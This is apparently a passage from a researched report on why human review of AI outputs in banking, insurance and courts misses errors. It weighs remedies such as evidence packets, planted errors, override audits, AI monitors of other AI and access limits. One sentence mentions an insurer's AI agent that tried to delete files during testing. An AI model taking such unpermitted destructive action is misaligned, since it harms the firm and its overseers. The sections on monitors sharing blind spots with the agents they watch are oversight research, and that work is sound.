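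Too little time and missing evidence are different problems, though they often look alike from outside. Giving Cigna's doctors ten minutes per claim would have made little difference if they still didn't open the patient's file. More time alone would also have done little for the Earnest employees who had to explain the model's refusals. The London trader, by contrast, had the right figure on the screen but was not in the habit of looking at it.

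Targets can shorten reviews even when the reviewer has the file. A 2024 ProPublica article, reposted by the American physicians' organisation PNHP, described how long Cigna expected its medical directors to spend on each request. Early in 2022, its dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure or medicine in advance, and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. Doctors told a colleague named Day that they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes. For PxDx claims, Cigna sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many they had cleared. Neither document shows how accurate the decisions were, so the link between targets and errors is plausible but unmeasured.

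None of these cases clearly involves a reviewer who recognised an error but lacked the power to stop it. The second monitoring team in London seems to have been able only to email another desk, but the trader had already cancelled the order by then. The Earnest employees come closer, because their task was to explain a refusal, not to reconsider it. A better example is the life insurer whose agent tried to delete files during testing.

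Shared assumptions can also cause a check to fail. The three people who handled the Revlon payment had time, authority and only one warning to read. More time or authority would not have helped, because they all misunderstood the same screen.

### Why cases can't give a failure rate

Failures of review become public far more often than successes. A bank has no reason to announce that a second clerk caught an extra zero, and it may not even record it. Many failures stay private as well. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to the internal report on which The Irish Times based its article. American banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for comparison. Former regulators and risk managers said that errors of this size were unusual elsewhere, but they would not have heard about most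 of them.

Even a complete count of near misses wouldn't measure how well the checkers perform. Suppose clerks at one bank make 1,000 very large errors a year and the second checker catches 990. At another bank, clerks make 20 and the checker catches ten. Both banks have ten near misses, but the detection rates are 99% and 50%. The fall from 13 to ten at Citigroup is also small enough to be chance.

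Appeals have a similar problem, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again. The success rate of appeals wouldn't be a good estimate of the error rate among the denials that weren't appealed, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. Van Terheyden, for example, was a physician who could recognise a bad medical argument and was willing to pursue a $350 bill for months.

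The errors that become public are also unusually easy to notice. An $81 trillion credit distorts a bank's balances within hours, and a mistaken sale of $1.4 billion moves share prices across Europe. But if the loan officer overlooks the electrician's private debt, the bank may notice nothing until he stops paying, and it will probably record an ordinary default.

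## Tests of ways to make review work better

In several of these cases, reviewers lacked the right evidence or compared a figure with itself. A firm can give reviewers better evidence, change when they see the AI's answer, or test them with planted errors. It can also restrict the AI so there is less to catch. Researchers have tested some of these measures far more thoroughly than others, often outside finance.

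### Showing the evidence beside the output

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, November 2026) presents a framework for software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. Lonkar proposes giving the reviewer a packet of evidence for every extracted figure. The packet contains the value, an image of the text it came from, its location in the document, the software's confidence, any conversion the software made and the result of any arithmetic check.

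In Lonkar's example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment of 480,000 in parentheses, meaning that the money went out. Software that reports a positive 480,000 gets the digits right but records the payment as a receipt. A reviewer who sees only the number has no reason to object. With the packet, she also sees the parentheses and a warning that the running balance doesn't add up.

In the electrician's case, the image would show the word "turnover" beside £61,000, so the loan officer could spot the mistake without searching the tax return. The packet would not help her find the payment to the private lender, because the software never extracted that payment and so produced no evidence about it.

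Lonkar has not tested the packet on reviewers, but some evidence from law suggests that showing people the source helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The paper also cites research which found that explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, whereas evidence they could check made them less likely to do so.

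Lonkar also wants firms to record four outcomes of review:

- the reviewer corrects an error;
- the reviewer accepts an error;
- the reviewer changes a correct output;
- the reviewer escalates a case she can't settle.

As with approval rates, the bank can interpret these records only if someone else establishes the right answers. Even then, an officer could raise her detection rate by escalating every hard case, so the bank also needs to check how many cases she escalates.

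### An AI assistant for the reviewer

A July 2026 experiment by Worledge and colleagues tested an AI that helps people check a creditor's paperwork. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the company by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and that the court should have awarded less money in 10%.

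The assistant uses GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. It finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement, extracts quotes, and discards any quote it can't locate in the original file. It then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the quotes. The quote check prevents it from citing invented text, but it can still cite a real quote that doesn't establish whether the requirement is met, or miss the page that does.

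The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the analysis covers 204 reviews from each group. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and average review time fell by 26%. Time fell by 24% to 34% on five of the seven requirements, and the reductions on the other two could have been due to chance.

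Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. This was the largest statistically clear improvement. The counts below, derived from the study's published accuracy, precision and recall, show which errors the students avoided.

| Requirement | Defects in the files | Defects missed, without → with AI | Valid items rejected, without → with AI |
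|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 |

The assistant reduced students' errors on the charge-off balance from 29 to 11. They made 17 fewer wrongful rejections but caught only one more defect. When they checked whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the assistant helped them catch six more defects, but they also wrongly rejected five more valid requests. Their accuracy on that check barely changed, even though debtors would have been better protected.

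The court may benefit less than these results suggest, because it rarely rejects anything. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had serious defects. An assistant that mainly stops people from rejecting valid requests would do little to help the court catch defective ones. Some of the students' apparent errors are also debatable, because the researchers took the majority view of three research assistants as the right answer, and those three agreed only moderately on the charge-off balance after adjusting for chance.

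The assistant gave wrong recommendations about 7% of the time. Students who used it caught most of these mistakes, but they generally did worse on those cases than students without it, because it misled some who would have been right on their own. Students who used it still did better overall because its correct recommendations were much more common. A less accurate assistant could do more harm than good, particularly if reviewers kept trusting it as much.

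Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. People in the lending experiments did worse than the algorithm, perhaps because they had no documents to check its advice against.

No group saw the quotes without the recommendations, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It also lasted only four hours, and court staff with four minutes per case and months of experience might check the quotes less often. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that could test this.

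### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Suppose the bank's software extracts the applicant's income from 1,000 files. It gives 900 of the figures a confidence score of 99% and the other 100 a score of 80%. If these percentages are accurate, nine of the 900 figures and 20 of the 100 are wrong. An officer who checks only the 100 low-scoring figures and catches 70% of their errors corrects 14, leaving 15 errors across all 1,000 files. At six minutes per figure, she needs ten hours. Checking the other 900 would take 90 more hours and catch about six more errors.

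Suppose 30 of the 900 confident figures belong to self-employed applicants, and the software has copied turnover instead of profit for all 30. Its confidence is high because the numbers are clearly printed and it has read them correctly. No one reviews these files, so the bank has about 45 wrong figures instead of 15. The officer still corrects 14, so her results show no sign of the extra errors.

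Lonkar warns that software's confidence in reading a piece of text is little evidence that it has correctly identified the text's role in the document. A bank therefore has to test confidence scores on the fact it relies on, which here is the applicant's income, rather than on whether the software read the digits correctly.

The right threshold also depends on what an error costs. Let q be the probability that an output is right, r the probability that it is wrong after review, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. Lonkar shows that review is worthwhile when:

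q < 1 − r − c/L

If review costs £5 and leaves a 1% chance of error, the bank should review outputs below 98% confidence when an error costs £500, but only those below 74% when an error costs £20. The formula assumes that q is accurate, so a bank using it would not review the 30 turnover figures either, unless errors were expensive enough to justify checking figures at 99% confidence.

A separate check that doesn't use the confidence score can catch some of these errors. For example, simple software could compare the extracted income with the profit line on the tax return and send any mismatch to the officer. The bank should also check a random sample of high-confidence outputs. By Lonkar's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one figure in 1,000 is wrong would require checking about 2,995 figures and finding no errors, which would take about 300 hours at six minutes each.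 The bank would need to check more if many of the figures came from the same type of form, since their errors would tend to occur together.

The test on small businesses' bank transactions described earlier involved no reviewers, so it doesn't show how selective review affects them. Selective review might change how they work, because a much larger share of the items in their queue would be wrong. In the first version of the example, a fifth of the officer's files are wrong, compared with about 3% if she checked them all. The research on rare targets suggests that this higher rate could make her more alert.

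### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A bank can hide the AI's answer until the officer has entered her own. In the electrician's case, she would read his tax return and enter £34,000. The software would then show her that the AI had entered £61,000, so she wouldn't have to notice the difference herself. If she also had to list his debts before seeing the AI's list, she would have a reason to read his bank statements and might find the private lender.

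Green and Chen tested this order in their 2019 lending experiment. Judging before seeing the algorithm's prediction closed about half the accuracy gap between people who saw the prediction immediately and the algorithm alone. But the gain was small, and the participants were not loan officers. The German savings bank's advisers also judged first, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's rating from the start, so it doesn't show whether the order helped.

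The officer has to do most of the work herself, so the bank loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A busy officer may also type a quick guess because she knows the AI's answer will follow, or defend her first answer after the AI has given her good reason to change it. A bank could reduce this extra work by hiding only one or two important facts, or by using the method on a random tenth of files. The method is harder to apply to a drafted memo, which has no single answer to hide.

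When the officer judges first, the bank can also compare her first and final answers to see how often the AI changes her mind and in which direction. A European lender that needs to show how strongly it relies on a score could use these records as evidence.

### Planting known errors

A bank can measure its officers' detection rate directly by altering some AI outputs and putting them in the review queues without telling the officers which ones. Airport security uses the same method when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The bank knows which outputs it altered, so it can count how many the officers catch. It must make sure that any altered outputs they miss never reach a customer.

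The invented bank's 15 officers each check about 67 memos a day. If the bank plants one error per officer per day, each officer will have seen 20 after four working weeks. An officer who catches 14 has a measured detection rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If the whole team caught 210 of its 300 planted errors, its true rate would probably be between 65% and 75%. The bank could therefore learn quite quickly whether its review works, but it would need much longer to judge an individual officer fairly.

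The quality of the measurement depends on which errors the bank plants. If it only adds zeros to incomes, it will measure how well officers notice that one kind of error. Deleting a real debt from the AI's summary would be a better test of whether they read the statements. The bank could also use old files in which the AI made mistakes, as long as the officers don't remember the files.

Planting errors also changes the work being measured. If the AI gets 0.5% of memos wrong, an officer encounters a real error about once every three days. Planting one error a day makes errors four times as common, which might make her more alert. That may be useful, but the bank would have to keep planting errors to preserve the effect. The breast-screening research on planted cases mentioned earlier is not especially encouraging.

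None of the studies of working lenders, advisers and accountants described earlier planted errors in the workers' queues. The default-judgment experiment came closest, in that the researchers established the right answers before the students reviewed the files.

### Auditing overrides

In an override audit, someone checks whether reviewers were right when they overrode the AI. Lonkar suggests logging each action with the time, a reason code and any later correction.

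An audit can reveal differences between officers. If a bank assigns files at random and one officer overrides 1% of recommendations while another overrides 9%, at least one of them is probably making poor decisions, but the rates don't show which. If the bank responds by setting a target of 5%, the first officer may start changing correct outputs to meet it.

An audit that covers only overrides also misses the errors that officers accepted. In the earlier example, the AI gets 40 of 1,000 memos wrong, and officers catch 28 of those errors but wrongly change about five correct memos. An auditor can recheck the 33 overrides in just over three hours and will find that most were justified. The 12 missed errors are among the other 967 memos. Rechecking all of those would take almost 97 hours, and a random sample of 100 would contain only about one error. Planted errors are a quicker way to estimate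 what officers miss, while an audit is better at finding false corrections.

Costello and colleagues' experiment with trade credit comes closest to a full test of overrides because, unlike an ordinary audit, it included a comparison group without the extra discretion. The experiment did not test whether auditing people's overrides improves their later decisions. A bank could test this by giving a random half of its officers regular feedback on their overrides, then comparing how the two groups handle planted errors.

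### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

The main argument for AI monitoring is that people can't read everything an agent does. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's view that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The FSB therefore expects that firms with many agents will need AI to alert people to problems.

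Some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar idea, using AI to assess other AI, according to The Asian Banker. They are members of IOSCO, which calls the method "AI as a judge" in a non-binding toolkit for supervisors. IOSCO issued the toolkit in May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The Asian Banker article describes experiments by regulators, so it doesn't show how well the method works in banks.

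Using a monitor to select which actions officers check could save a lot of their time. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 200 are wrong, and the monitor flags 160 of the wrong actions and 1% of the right ones. Checking the resulting 358 alerts at six minutes each would take about five officers, compared with 286 to check every action. But officers would never see the other 40 wrong actions, which may be the ones that look most convincing.

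The main objection is that the monitor and the agent may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A bank that upgrades both its agent and its monitor may therefore have fewer errors, but the monitor may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

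Using a monitor from a different developer only partly reduces shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models judged the same claims, using 15 models from five families. The researchers also used probes, which are simple statistical tools, to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26.

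If two models each misjudge 10% of claims and their errors are unrelated, they will both misjudge the same claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. With 0.26, it rises to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the rate for independent models. The study found that mixing model families lowered the correlation without reducing the shared blind spot. It also notes that errors may be more closely related when one model judges text that another has written, which is what a monitor does.

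Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well specialised decision models and general language models grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to work harder. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreements among the human raters or unwritten conventions, so the result doesn't prove that every judge misunderstood the work.

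A monitor's access to information may matter more than who made it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that how a judge is connected to the task matters more than which judge is chosen or how it is tuned. A monitor that reads only the electrician's draft memo can't detect the missing debt, however capable it is. The FSB similarly considers benchmarking most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. In the electrician's case, a monitor that looked up his debts at a credit agency would be more useful than another language model reading the same summary.

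### Limits that leave less to judge

Better evidence, planted errors and AI monitors are all meant to make someone more likely to notice a wrong output. Limits on the value an AI can handle, what it can access or what it can do reduce the number of outputs a person has to judge, or the damage from errors they miss.

If the invented bank's 12 missed errors a day cost £1,000 each on average, raising the officers' detection rate from 70% to 85% would cut the daily loss from £12,000 to £6,000. A cap on loan size that halved the average cost of an error would save the same amount, and it would work equally well when the officers were tired. The bank would have to give up some profitable large loans or have officers prepare them without the AI.

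Access limits work in a similar way. If an agent can't reach the payment system, nobody has to watch for payments it might send by mistake. The FSB's draft suggests giving agents only the permissions they need for their tasks, and restricting their contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the agents can use those systems safely. Software enforces these limits before an officer sees anything, just as the hard blocks stopped most of Citigroup's London order.

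A bank can also ask people to approve rules instead of individual actions. The Asian Banker describes an FSB case study of a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes detection rules, and the fraud team approves each new rule before the bank uses it. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. The article doesn't report how many proposals the team rejected, so it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed. Reviewers make far fewer decisions this way than if they checked each payment, but a bad rule they miss could block thousands of genuine customers.

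Limits on value do little to protect people whom the bank wrongly refuses, because a refusal moves no money. To protect them, the bank has to restrict which actions the AI can take, for example by letting it recommend approvals but leaving every refusal to an officer who works from the original documents.
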